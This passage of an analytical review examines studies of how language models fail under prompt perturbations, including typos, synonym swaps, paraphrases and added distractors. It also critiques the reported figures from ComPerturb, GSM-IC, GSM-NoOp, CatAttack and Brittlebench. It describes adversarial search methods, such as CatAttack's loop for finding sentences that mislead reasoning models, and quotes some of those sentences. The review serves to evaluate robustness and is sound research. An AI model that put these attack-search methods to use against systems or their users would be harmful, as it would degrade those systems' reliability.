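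The first step, PromptAnatomy, splits a prompt into sentences and has a language model label each one as role, directive, additional information, output format or examples. The directive is the core of the instruction, the sentence or sentences that state the task. People then checked the labels. The second step, ComPerturb, changes only one part at a time. It inserts symbols into words, swaps in synonyms, deletes words, rewrites sentences or removes the whole part. Unlike TextFooler, it doesn't use the tested model's answers to choose the next edit.

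The tests used four tasks: answering medical questions, translating, judging password strength, and writing code. The table shows the average failure rate (%) across all models and tasks, from the August 2025 preprint of *Are All Prompt Components Value-Neutral?*. In the control group, the edits left all five meaningful parts unchanged.

| Damaged part | Symbols inserted | Synonyms | Sentences rewritten | Whole part removed |
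|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role | 52.2 | 51.8 | 53.0 | 53.4 |
| Directive | 60.4 | 59.7 | 59.9 | 84.7 |
| Additional information | 54.8 | 55.2 | 56.0 | 61.8 |
| Output format | 52.8 | 53.6 | 54.0 | 54.6 |
| Examples | 52.7 | 53.2 | 53.7 | 54.8 |
| Control | 54.2 | 54.7 | 54.7 | 61.4 |

The paper calls these figures attack success rates, but they count every wrong answer, including those the model would have given anyway. The control group already fails more than half the time. Inserting symbols into the directive raises that rate by only about 6 points, and rewriting the directive raises it by about 5. Damaging the role makes no visible difference, with failure rates slightly below the control's.

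The directive therefore looks like the most fragile part, but a "success rate" of 60% makes it seem much more fragile than it is. The effect varies between models. On the medical questions, symbols in the directive raised Gemma 3's failure rate from 40.5% to 60.5%, but Claude 3.7's only from 55.5% to 58.5%. Removing the directive has a much larger effect. GPT-4o failed 99.5% of the translation items without it, as one would expect when nothing in the prompt asks for a translation.

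The paper also concludes that changes to meaning, such as synonyms and rewriting, do more harm than inserted symbols, but its averages give little support for this. The averages for all three kinds of edit are within a point of each other in the directive and differ by at most 1.2 points in the other parts.

ComPerturb also filters the altered prompts, which raises the reported failure rates further. The filter keeps the 20% of prompts whose perplexity, a measure of how unexpected the text is to a language model, rose the most from the original. This selects the strangest prompts, although according to the paper it keeps the wording plausible. With the filter, the failure rate for symbols in the directive rises from 60.4% to 67.6%. The control's rises almost as much, from 54.2% to 61.2%, so the gap between them stays at about 6 points.

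The paper reports that ComPerturb beats PromptRobust's methods on all four tasks, but the two may not have started from equally good prompts. When GPT-4o wrote code, it failed at most 29% of the time under PromptRobust's attacks but at least 43% of the time in ComPerturb's unfiltered control group.

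## What do added distractors do?

A distractor adds text that the model should ignore but leaves every original word in place, so if the answer gets worse, missing information can't be the reason. With typos and word swaps it could be, because they can remove something the model needed.

Distractors range from gibberish to details that seem to belong to the task. The table shows three kinds added to an arithmetic problem from *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024). In the original problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, so he has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis.

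| Kind of distractor | Added text | Right answer | Tempting mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless string | "k7RzpWqx" | 190 | None |
| Unrelated sentence | "Oliver's neighbour wears size 9 shoes." | 190 | Use the 9 somewhere: 190 + 9 = 199 |
| Plausible detail | Five of Sunday's kiwis "were a bit smaller than average" | 190 | Leave out the small ones: 190 − 5 = 185 |

The first two distractors are invented, but the third comes from the paper. It misled Llama 3 8B and o1-mini, a reasoning model (one trained to write out its steps at length before answering). Each subtracted the five small kiwis from Sunday's total and answered 185.

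Meaningless strings usually do little harm. In PromptRobust, they were among the least harmful of the seven methods. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) put random tokens (words or pieces of words) or unrelated text before factual prompts, and both slightly lowered the score that Llama-3.1-8B gave to the correct next word. Text on a related topic could help. The model's top answers to "In Argentina, people speak the language of" included "love" and "football", but they shifted to "Spanish" and similar words when the prompt came after a sentence about Russian being spoken in Russia.

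### Unrelated sentences in school mathematics

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, built the GSM-IC test from 100 problems in GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics questions. They added one template-based sentence to each problem, varying whether the sentence was on topic, whether it mentioned someone connected to the people in the problem, and whether its number was similar in size to the others. They checked by hand that the sentences were acceptable English and did not change the solution. This produced 58,052 altered problems, and the main tests used a random sample of 4,000. These are sampled distractors, because nobody chose the sentences for their effect on a particular model.

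With a prompt that included one worked example, OpenAI's Codex model solved 95.0% of the original problems and 72.4% of those with a distractor added. Accuracy was 63.1% when the added sentence was on topic and 80.7% when it was off topic. The size of the number in the added sentence had less effect.

Shi and colleagues also counted how many of the 100 problems Codex solved with every added sentence they tried, about 40 per problem on average. It did so for only 6%, 66 points below its average accuracy of 72.4%. The 6% is a sampled worst case, based on the most harmful sentence tried for each problem.

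The 95.0% starting score is probably too high because Shi and colleagues kept only problems that had been solved with at least one of their prompting methods. On a broader set of GSM8K problems, accuracy with the same prompt was 60.3%. Regression to the mean may therefore explain part of the drop, as it may in PromptRobust.

Some wrong answers didn't use the irrelevant number. In one problem, Maria buys an $8 bar of soap that lasts two months, so a year's supply costs $48. The added sentence says that her neighbour buys shampoo every 10 months. With one prompting method, Codex applied the 10 months to Maria and answered $960. With another, it didn't use the 10, but it also didn't account for each bar lasting two months, and answered $96.

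The distractors mostly made Codex less likely to answer correctly, but it could still solve nearly all the altered problems. When Shi and colleagues drew 20 answers to each problem, at least one was correct 99.7% of the time, and taking the most common answer raised accuracy from 72.4% to 88.1%. Adding "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions" to the prompt also raised accuracy, to 77.8%.

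### Details that look relevant

The kiwi problem comes from GSM-NoOp, a set of math problems to which Mirzadeh and colleagues added details that seem relevant but don't affect the answer. The table compares accuracy on these problems with accuracy on ordinary GSM-Symbolic problems, which are GSM8K questions with new names and numbers.

| Model | Ordinary problems (%) | With a plausible detail (%) | Performance drop rate |
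|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7 | 18.0 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.6 | 18.6 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 63.1 | 0.34 |
| o1-mini | 94.5 | 66.0 | 0.30 |
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 77.4 | 0.17 |

The paper's summary gives the largest drop as 65%. This appears to mean percentage points, because Phi-3-mini's score fell by 65.7 points, from 83.7% on the original GSM8K questions to 18.0% on the questions with added distractors.

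Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that the models match patterns from their training data instead of reasoning formally. School problems rarely contain a number that the solver doesn't need, so a model may learn to turn every number into a calculation. The researchers also showed the models eight worked solutions to versions of the same question with different numbers and no distractor. These examples should have made the right method obvious, but the scores of the models they highlight hardly recovered. Some weaker models did improve considerably.

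In one of their examples, o1-preview made a clear mistake. Liam buys school supplies at stated prices, and the question asks what he should pay now, mentioning that prices were 10% lower last year. The total is $291.00, but o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90.

In another example, the error is harder to blame on the model. The question is how much more 10 loaves cost than 10 muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The intended answer is $60, the difference in price between the two purchases. Both o1 models left out the donated items and answered $39. A person might do the same, because the wording makes the donation sound like it should affect the calculation.

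### Would a careful reader ignore the detail?

Mirzadeh and colleagues hadn't released their distractors, so *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a 2026 replication, used Claude Opus 4.6 to write new ones in the same style, producing 945 usable problems. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each added detail was irrelevant, ambiguous or relevant, and rated only 117 (12.4%) as irrelevant.

On the unfiltered set, accuracy fell by almost as much as in the original study. On the 117 filtered problems, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 percentage points, and none of the drops was statistically distinguishable from zero. Better models can't explain the difference, because the replication used the version of GPT-4o that was current when the original paper came out. A test of only 117 problems could miss a real drop of a few points, but not one as large as GPT-4o's 32-point drop in the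 original test.

The replication concludes that the models were making a reasonable inference. People usually mention a detail because it matters, so a model that subtracts the small fruit from the count may be inferring that the question mentions them for a reason.

That explanation probably accounts for part of the original drop, but the filter may have removed difficult distractors as well as unfair ones. One rejected detail was that officials later reclassified three of a player's baskets as two-pointers. This could change his total, so it isn't a distractor. Another was that the same bags held 8 kg last season, which a careful reader would ignore when the question is about this season. If a detail leads one model to a wrong calculation, the model doing the filtering may also judge it relevant. When Claude Opus did the filtering, it kept 36% of the problems, three times as many as GPT-5.5,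 although the drops on that set were also indistinguishable from zero. Human judgements of the same details would help settle how many were fair.

### Sentences found by search

Nobody used a model's answers to choose the distractors in GSM-IC. Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, did search for harmful additions, using a method called CatAttack:

1. GPT-4o adds text before or after a mathematics problem, aiming to cause a wrong answer without changing the problem.
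2. DeepSeek V3, a cheaper model than the intended targets, tries to solve it.
3. Another model checks the answer. If it is correct, GPT-4o sees the failed attempt and tries again, up to 20 times.
4. The researchers try the successful additions on DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model.

The search started with 1,618 problems that V3 had solved and, for 574 of them, found an addition that made V3 answer incorrectly. In 114 of those 574, the addition also appeared to make R1 answer incorrectly. People checked the R1 cases by hand. Only 60% of the altered problems kept their original meaning, and R1's answer was actually wrong in about 80% of those, so roughly half of the apparent failures were real.

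Rajeev and colleagues chose three sentences that they could add to any problem and tested them on 225 more problems. The table shows how many times more often each model gave a wrong answer than on the unaltered problems.

| Added sentence | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen 32B trained on R1's answers |
|---|---|---|
| "Remember, always save at least 20% of your earnings for future investments." | 1.7 | 1.94 |
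| "Interesting fact: cats sleep for most of their lives." | 1.0 | 1.24 |
| "Could the answer possibly be around 175?" | 2.0 | 1.24 |
| Wrong with any of the three | 3.0 | 2.83 |

The best-known claim from the paper is that the sentence about cats more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. The table doesn't support it, showing no increase for R1 and an increase of about a quarter for the Qwen model. (These figures come from the March 2025 version, which Rajeev and colleagues revised that July.)

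The threefold increase in the last row also needs care. R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%, so it still solved more than 95% of the problems. The combined figure gives the model three chances to fail. If R1 has a 1.5% chance of an error on any one attempt, three attempts at the unaltered problem would produce at least one error about 4.4% of the time:

$$1-(1-0.015)^3 \approx 0.044$$

The same calculation for the Qwen model gives 8.2%, compared with a reported 8.0%. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which probably makes both estimates too high, since a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same hard problems. Even so, much of the threefold increase could come from comparing three attempts with one. The results for single sentences are a fairer comparison, but at these error rates they are based on very few wrong answers.

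The experiment also has no control with randomly chosen sentences. It compares altered problems with repeated runs of the originals, so it can't separate the effect of the search from the effect of adding any sentence. The search used V3, so a search against R1 itself might find more damaging sentences.

The question about 175 suggests an answer, so it isn't quite irrelevant either. In one geometry problem, R1 correctly found a length of 61. With the question added, it failed to find a consistent solution and settled on 175, citing the suggestion as a reason.

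Its answer to that problem also grew from 2,346 tokens to 16,420. Longer answers cost more and take more time even when correct, so Rajeev and colleagues measured how often the added sentences made an answer longer than a given multiple of its original length.

| Model | Over 1.5 times as long (%) | Over twice as long (%) | Over 4 times as long (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 16.8 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
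| o1 | 26.4 | 9.9 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 28.0 | 16.2 | 4.8 |
| Qwen 32B trained on R1's answers | 42.2 | 32.5 | 15.3 |

These figures probably overstate the effect, since a reasoning model's answers vary in length even when the prompt doesn't change. The table doesn't show how often a second run of the unaltered problem would exceed the same limits.

### More recent reasoning models

*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, January 2026) tests longer distractors on 11 datasets. Each distractor is a random document, an unrelated chat between a real user and a chatbot, or a text that a model wrote to resemble the question without helping to answer it. None was found by searching for text that made the tested models fail. The table gives scores on AIME25, a set of competition mathematics problems.

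| Model | No distractor | Random document | Unrelated chat | Look-alike text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 93.0 | 86.7 | 85.4 | 90.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 (May 2025) | 76.0 | 69.8 | 69.3 | 41.4 |
| Qwen3 4B Thinking | 82.7 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 59.3 |

The two strongest models lost between 3 and 8 points, and look-alike text hurt them no more than random documents did. Look-alikes were much more harmful on some other tasks. Gemini's score on MultihopRAG, which requires combining facts from several documents, fell from 84.0 to 33.0 with look-alikes but only to 81.0 with a random document.

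The paper's headline figure is a drop of up to 80%, for a small model based on Llama 8B. This figure uses the harmonic mean, which falls sharply when any one score is close to zero, and the model scored 0.8 on one task. The drop is 45% with an ordinary average of the same 11 scores. Lee and colleagues also attribute a large fall on BBQ, a test of social bias, to random distractors, but in their results table that fall appears under look-alike text. Gemini scored 94.0 on BBQ without a distractor, 90.0 with a random document and 60.5 with a look-alike.

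Accuracy declined as the models' reasoning grew longer. This fits the long wrong answers from CatAttack, although difficult problems also tend to produce more reasoning and more errors.

Some newer models perform well when the irrelevant material is easy to separate from the rest. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) added irrelevant rules to four-step logic problems. Several models, including gpt-oss:20b and qwen3.5-9b, still solved every problem with 128 extra rules, but the accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 fell to 65% with 64 extra rules. As a group, reasoning models did no better than ordinary ones. Training can also help. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* that models they trained on problems with strong distractors did better even on types of problem that were not in the training set.

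### Background that users include

Unnecessary background is the natural counterpart of a distractor. Someone asking for a refund might explain why they were shopping, or ask a new question at the end of a long chat about something else. Zhang, Huang and colleagues argue in *GSM-Noise* that models often struggle with such messages because they don't filter out the irrelevant details before reasoning.

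Of these distractors, the unrelated chats in Lee and colleagues' tests are the most similar to a user's own earlier messages. On simulated customer-service tasks for a shop, adding the chats lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 74.8 to 40.0, while adding a random document lowered it only to 70.4. A chat contains requests of its own, and the model may have trouble identifying which ones still apply. But the chats came from strangers, and a user's own earlier messages are more likely to be relevant to the current question.

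Shi and colleagues also tried passages about football games, which naturally contain many facts irrelevant to any given question. Telling Codex to ignore irrelevant information raised its accuracy there from 67.4% to 68.9%, a much smaller gain than on GSM-IC. The instruction may be harder to follow when the irrelevant facts are a natural part of the passage than when they come from one odd sentence added to it.

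Real background also differs from a test distractor in that nobody has checked that it is irrelevant. The customer's reason for shopping might determine whether they qualify for a refund. A model that ignored every extra detail would do perfectly on GSM-IC but badly with that customer, so a useful test also needs prompts in which the added detail changes the answer.

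## Does the changed wording keep its meaning?

When GPT-5.5 reviewed the details added to the kiwi-style problems, it rejected most of them as ambiguous or relevant. Rewording an instruction can also change the task. Suppose a model marks science homework with the instruction "Mark the answer correct if it mentions evaporation", and a tester changes "mentions" to "explains". The model now fails a student who wrote only "because of evaporation". It followed the new instruction, but its score drops because the tester still compares its marks with the original ones.

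A rewording that changes an instruction's meaning is a flaw in the test. If this happens more often with word swaps than with fluent paraphrases, word swaps will look more harmful than they are.

### Ways to check

Researchers use several checks for whether an edit keeps the meaning, and an edit can pass one but fail another. The table applies five of them to the homework instruction. The wordings are invented, and the verdicts are judgements, not measurements.

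| Check | What has to hold | "explains" for "mentions" | "Mrak the asnwer correct if it mentions evaporation" | "Count the answer as right so long as evaporation comes up in it" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same gold answer | The correct reply to every test item stays the same | Depends on the items | Pass | Pass |
| Same truth conditions | Exactly the same replies obey both versions | Fail | Pass | Pass |
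| Human judgement | People agree that the meaning is the same | Depends on the question asked | Probably pass | Pass |
| Embedding similarity | A program rates the two texts as close | Probably pass | Depends on the program | At risk, as most words differ |
| Fluency | The text reads like normal writing | Pass | Fail | Pass |

An instruction isn't true or false, so strictly it has no truth conditions (the circumstances in which a statement is true). As the nearest equivalent, the table records whether the same replies would comply with both the original and the changed wording.

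The result of the gold-answer check depends on the test items. If every student who mentions evaporation also explains it, the correct marks don't change and "explains" passes. If even one student mentions evaporation without explaining it, "explains" fails. A change in wording can also keep the meaning but change the right answer, as Morris, Lifland and colleagues point out in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. This happens when "why" is replaced with "wherefore" and the task is to say whether a passage is in modern or early modern English.

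Embedding similarity is the cheapest check. A program turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compares the directions of the two lists:

$$\text{similarity}(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

A score of 1 means the two vectors point the same way. The tester has to choose a minimum score, and a low minimum lets through swaps that change the meaning.

People's judgements of a rewording depend on what they are asked. Morris and colleagues note that earlier studies often asked how "similar" two texts were, and people may call two sentences similar because they share nearly all their words. Morris and colleagues instead asked people to rate their agreement that the change preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and proposed an average of 4 as the pass mark.

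### Synonym attacks under stricter rules

By that standard, the word-swapping programs of the time failed. TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28, and GeneticAttack, another synonym program, averaged 2.70. In one film review, TextFooler changed "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT's classification of the review changed from positive to negative, and a human reader might well judge the edited version negative too.

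A grammar checker found more errors in the altered version than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's texts, 32% of GeneticAttack's, and 38% overall. Many were errors that people rarely make. For example, across 3,115 texts, "a" appeared before a plural, as in "a grates, lanky flick", 20 times in the originals and 294 times in the altered versions.

Morris and colleagues then built a stricter version of TextFooler. They used human ratings to set the minimum similarity at 0.9 for swapped words and 0.98 for whole sentences, and they rejected any swap that added a grammar error. The table compares the two versions. Attack success is the share of texts for which that version found a change that made BERT give a wrong answer.

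| Dataset | Meaning rating, original rules | Meaning rating, strict rules | Attack success, original rules (%) | Attack success, strict rules (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0 | 13.9 |
| Yelp business reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2 | 5.3 |
| Short film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6 | 10.6 |
| SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | not rated | not rated | 94.5 | 7.2 |
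| MNLI (the same question, more varied texts) | not rated | not rated | 95.1 | 14.8 |

The success rate at fooling BERT fell by 71 to 88 percentage points. The word limit caused most of the drop, since removing it alone brought the rate back to between 53% and 87%. Removing the grammar check hardly changed the rate, so clumsy grammar wasn't what had fooled BERT.

Jin and colleagues reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than the GeneticAttack paper did for its own program, but that advantage came from TextFooler's looser limits. Under identical rules, GeneticAttack did slightly better.

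The fall can't all be attributed to false successes, though, because a sentence limit of 0.98 probably also rejects many harmless rewordings, including the last one in the homework table. BERT might have misclassified some of those too. Morris and colleagues leave open how BERT would handle full paraphrases that keep the meaning. Some successes did survive the strict rules. For example, changing "film" to "films" in a review that advised readers to skip the film and buy the soundtrack switched BERT's classification from negative to positive.

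The same problem appears in a much newer model. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) had Qwen 2.5-72B mark short science answers against a rubric, a list of marking criteria. They altered the students' answers, not the instruction. Paraphrasing made almost no difference or helped slightly. Typos lowered the grader's accuracy, and random synonym swaps lowered it most.

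A grader should notice differences in meaning. Deng and colleagues looked at two correct answers that the model marked wrong after a synonym swap, and observed that this can happen when the swap changes the answer's meaning or breaks its grammar. The gold mark was given to the student's original answer, so if the swap made a right answer wrong, the model graded it correctly but the test counted an error. Two examples can't show how often that happened, so the result is weak evidence that synonyms confuse the model.

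### What people accepted in PromptRobust

PromptRobust applied TextFooler to instructions with minimum similarities of 0.6 for words and 0.84 for sentences, well below 0.9 and 0.98. (The sentence limits are only roughly comparable, because the number depends on the program that computes it.)

In PromptRobust's human check, five evaluators judged whether 100 randomly chosen altered prompts kept the meaning of the originals. Zhu and colleagues left out the added strings and stock phrases, which don't change the original words. They report 85% as the minimum share of acceptable prompts in their text, but as the average over all evaluators and methods in a chart caption, so some methods may have scored lower.

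The evaluators rejected an instruction to "pause between" positive and negative, where the original said "choose between", and another that told the model to give its "rebuttal" instead of its response. They accepted an instruction with five misspelled words, including "grammXatically" and "respoOnding", which seems fair because a reader can still work out the task. They also accepted "Resolve the following mathematical answer", where the original said "question", though a stricter judge would have rejected it.

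Zhu and colleagues also repeated their analysis without the prompts that people judged unacceptable. The table gives the performance drop rates they published, next to plain averages of their figures for the 13 datasets.

| Method | Published, all prompts | Published, acceptable only | Plain average, all prompts | Plain average, acceptable only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger (typos) | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
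| DeepWordBug (typos) | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| TextFooler (word swaps) | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| BertAttack (word swaps) | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| CheckList (random string) | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| StressTest (stock phrase) | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Translation | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.23 |

The published averages rise for typos, which would be odd if the only change were the removal of the worst prompts. The plain averages make more sense, falling most for translations and word swaps, by about 0.05. Word swaps still do more damage than typos.

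Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing bad prompts. On one dataset, the drop rate for random strings fell from 0.24 to 0.13, although the human evaluators never judged those prompts, so something else must differ between the two analyses. It is also unclear how judgements on 100 prompts could be used to sort a collection of 4,788.

### Brittlebench's 99.8%

Romanou and colleagues checked the four edits in Brittlebench that were most likely to destroy meaning: typos, merged words, split words, and the deletion of small words such as "of". For each edit on each of six benchmarks, they used GPT-5 to compare 100 original questions with their altered versions and judge whether the edit had changed or removed anything needed to reach the same gold answer. All but five of the 2,400 pairs passed (99.8%). The failures came from edits to phrases such as "greater than", or from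 deleting the "of" or "to" that related two quantities.

Three experts also labelled 35 pairs for each combination of edit and benchmark, and their labels matched GPT-5's 94% of the time. GPT-5 rejected almost no pairs, so nearly all of the other 6% must be pairs where a person thought meaning had been lost and GPT-5 didn't. Romanou and colleagues take the 94% agreement as support for the 99.8% figure, but I think it is evidence against it.

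That 6% could matter.

 Suppose a model answers 79% of the original questions correctly, and can only guess among four options when a question is damaged. Its accuracy would fall by

$$0.06 \times (79 - 25) \approx 3 \text{ points}$$

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 79% on the original questions and lost about 3 points on average under these four edits, while GPT-5 lost about 6. Damaged questions could therefore account for all of Claude's loss and about half of GPT-5's. This estimate is pessimistic because it counts the human as right in every disagreement and every damaged question as unanswerable.

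However, GPT-5 and the experts saw each original beside its altered version, which makes it easy to tell what a mangled word was supposed to be. The tested models saw only the altered version. By default, Brittlebench gives each word a 50% chance of a typo, so the damage can be heavy. Asking people to answer the altered questions without seeing the originals would be a stricter test.

Romanou and colleagues also report an average embedding similarity of 0.962 for the edits other than paraphrases. This adds little evidence that the edits kept their meaning, because an average can be high even if a few questions have lost a crucial word. Annotators checked the paraphrases separately, and about 98% of their ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5.

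### Which drops survive a strict test?

Cao and colleagues went through every paraphrase in RobustAlpacaEval by hand, making corrections. This suits a benchmark of open-ended requests, which have no gold answers to compare. Some doubt remains about whether every paraphrase keeps its meaning, as with the spam paraphrase that contains an ambiguous "it".

A worst-case score is also much more sensitive to such slips than an average. One bad paraphrase among ten barely affects the average, but it may well be the one that sets the worst score. If a share *p* of the paraphrases changed the task, and the errors were independent, the chance that a request has at least one bad paraphrase among its ten would be

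$$1-(1-p)^{10}$$

The chance that a request has at least one bad paraphrase is 18% if 2% of paraphrases are bad, and 40% if 5% are. Llama-2-70b-chat's drop rate was 71%. If all the affected requests had a worst score of zero and the rest had the same original average as the full set, excluding the affected requests would lower the drop rate to 64% with 2% bad paraphrases and 51% with 5%. Careless paraphrasing could have inflated the result, but only a high rate of bad paraphrases would explain most of the drop.

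Typos keep the meaning less consistently. They fail any test of fluency, and on a strict reading of Brittlebench, some of the performance losses it reports are in doubt. PromptRobust's typos are in doubt mainly because it allows as many as 30 edits per prompt.

Word swaps are the hardest to judge. A swap that clearly keeps the meaning can still have a large effect, as "lacks" for "excludes" did in the tests by Mizrahi and colleagues. PromptRobust's averages combine swaps like that with others that change the meaning, such as one that produced an instruction to give the "address" to a mathematical problem. Zhu and colleagues didn't repeat their search under limits as strict as 0.9 and 0.98, so their results don't show how much of the drop came from instructions that had changed the task.

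## Which does more harm when one study tests both?

Brittlebench tests the same models on the same questions with typos and with paraphrases. Typos and other damage to individual words lowered every model's score more than paraphrases did, and the gap was over six percentage points for seven of the eight models. Some other studies found the same, but paraphrases did more harm in certain tests of search systems and summaries.

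### Brittlebench's changes and results

Romanou and colleagues make 15 kinds of change, which they sort into four groups.

| Group | Changes |
|---|---|
| Word-level edits | Typos, deleted small words, merged words, split words, spaces around punctuation, runs of extra spaces |
| Padding | Five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the text |
| Augmentation | A persona, an emotional phrase, or an explanatory paraphrase added to the question |
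| Paraphrasing | New vocabulary, new sentence structure, or free rewording |

The study applied the changes to six multiple-choice benchmarks covering general knowledge, science, mathematics, logic and common misconceptions. It tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and six open-weight models. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases. Each model answered each version of a question once.

The table shows the largest drop in accuracy for each group, in percentage points, using figures from the 23 October 2026 version of the paper. The paper averages a model's accuracy over the six benchmarks for each change, and the table reports the change with the lowest average. These prompts contained no solved examples.

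| Model | Original accuracy (%) | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.64 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 | 73.97 | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.53 | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.50 | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.71 | 9.27 | 7.17 | 0.79 | 1.18 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.41 | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
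| Llama-3.1-70B | 64.67 | 7.08 | 10.51 | 5.31 | −0.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.48 | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 |

Although the figure for Llama-3.1-8B is zero, all three types of paraphrase raised its accuracy, by 1.8 to 3.2 points. They also raised Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy by about 2 points.

The paper's headline drop of about 21% matches the padding result for Llama-3.1-8B, which comes from quotation marks. (*perturber* quotes a maximum of 12%, from an earlier version.) Such a large effect is surprising, since random strings were among the least harmful additions in PromptRobust. The grading program read only a letter inside a special tag, and part of the drop probably occurred because the model often gave no answer in that form. When the prompt included solved examples, quotation marks cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy to 10.7%, below the roughly 25% expected from guessing among four options.

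Unreadable answers may also inflate the word-level drops. In the main results, typos, deleted small words and runs of spaces lowered Claude's score by an average of 5.1 points. When Romanou and colleagues left out questions with unreadable answers in a separate analysis of the same three edits, the drop was only 2.8 points. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the second analysis seems to give larger benchmarks more weight. Asking Claude to reason step by step reduced the drop only slightly, to 2.4 points.

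### Which word-level edits do the harm?

The word-level group mixes severe edits with mild ones. The next table averages the published drops for each edit over the eight models.

| Change | Average drop (points) | Smallest to largest |
|---|---|---|
| Typos | 7.9 | 4.3 to 9.3 |
| Deleted small words | 6.3 | 4.6 to 8.3 |
| Runs of extra spaces | 4.6 | 1.2 to 9.4 |
| Split words | 2.4 | 0.5 to 6.3 |
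| Merged words | 1.3 | 0.0 to 3.8 |
| Spaces around punctuation | 0.7 | −0.1 to 3.7 |
| Paraphrase, new sentence structure | 0.6 | −2.4 to 5.7 |
| Paraphrase, new vocabulary | 0.3 | −2.7 to 4.8 |
| Paraphrase, free rewording | 0.0 | −3.2 to 4.6 |

Typos clearly do more harm than any of the paraphrases, but merged words are only slightly worse than a change of sentence structure.

The word-level group also had more chances to include a very bad member, because it has six and the paraphrase group has only three. Using the worst of three randomly chosen word-level edits, instead of the worst of all six, would lower the group's figure by 0.7 to 2.3 points, depending on the model. Claude's would fall from 6.5 to 5.4 and GPT-5's from 9.3 to 8.0. Group size therefore explains only a small part of the gap.

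The strength of the typos could explain more. Brittlebench gives each word a 50% chance of a typo, while *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) alters one letter in only 5% to 30% of the words. Romanou and colleagues found that the accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B fell fairly steadily as they added typos.

It's hard to say how many typos would make a fair match for a paraphrase. A paraphrase can replace most of the words in a question, so it is the larger edit if we count changed words. But a fluent paraphrase is much easier for a person to read than a question with half its words misspelled.

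Some word-level edits also make code fail even where the logic is right, because the models copy the damage into their programs. In one case, a model wrote "numbe r" for the variable "number". On HumanEval, a test of writing code, Qwen3-32B fell from 37.2% on the original prompts to 0.9% after word-level edits. On GSM8K's mathematics problems, where a stray space can't break the answer in this way, it fell less, from 65.1% to 50.2%, and Llama-3.3-70B fell only from 53.8% to 50.5%.

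### Are the paraphrases harmless?

Romanou and colleagues call the paraphrases "comparatively benign", but they suggest that GPT-4o may have made the questions easier by standardising their language. Models may also do better on text written by a model. Either explanation fits the gains of the two Llama 3.1 models. Paraphrases written by people may be harder, and the paper cites earlier work by Sun and colleagues in which human-written instructions consistently lowered scores.

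Those gains also depended on the rest of the prompt. When the prompt included solved examples, paraphrasing lowered Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy by 3.3 to 4.3 points, not far from the 5.9-point drop caused by its most harmful word-level edit.

GPT-5 is the clearest exception in the main results, losing 4.6 to 5.7 points on each type of paraphrase. But it lost at least 3.5 points under every change outside the padding group. Even spaces around punctuation lowered its score by 3.7 points, while no other model lost more than 1.1. Since such different edits all lowered its score, part of the loss may come from something other than the wording, such as a difference in how the runs were set up. The paper has no repeated runs to check this. If something other than the wording accounted for 3.5 points of each loss, about 6 points would remain for typos and 1 to 2 for paraphrases, which is much closer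 to the other models.

The size of GPT-5's paraphrase loss is uncertain. Romanou and colleagues repeatedly resampled the six benchmarks and got a 95% interval of 0.7 to 12.4 points for GPT-5 and 0.0 to 1.5 points for Claude.

Brittlebench uses one type of paraphrase for all its questions, so these figures don't show the effect of the worst paraphrase of each question. The 45-point gap between Llama-2-70b-chat's best and worst scores in RobustAlpacaEval comes from selecting the wording separately for each request. The benchmarks' results are closer on average scores, which changed far less than the worst scores in RobustAlpacaEval.

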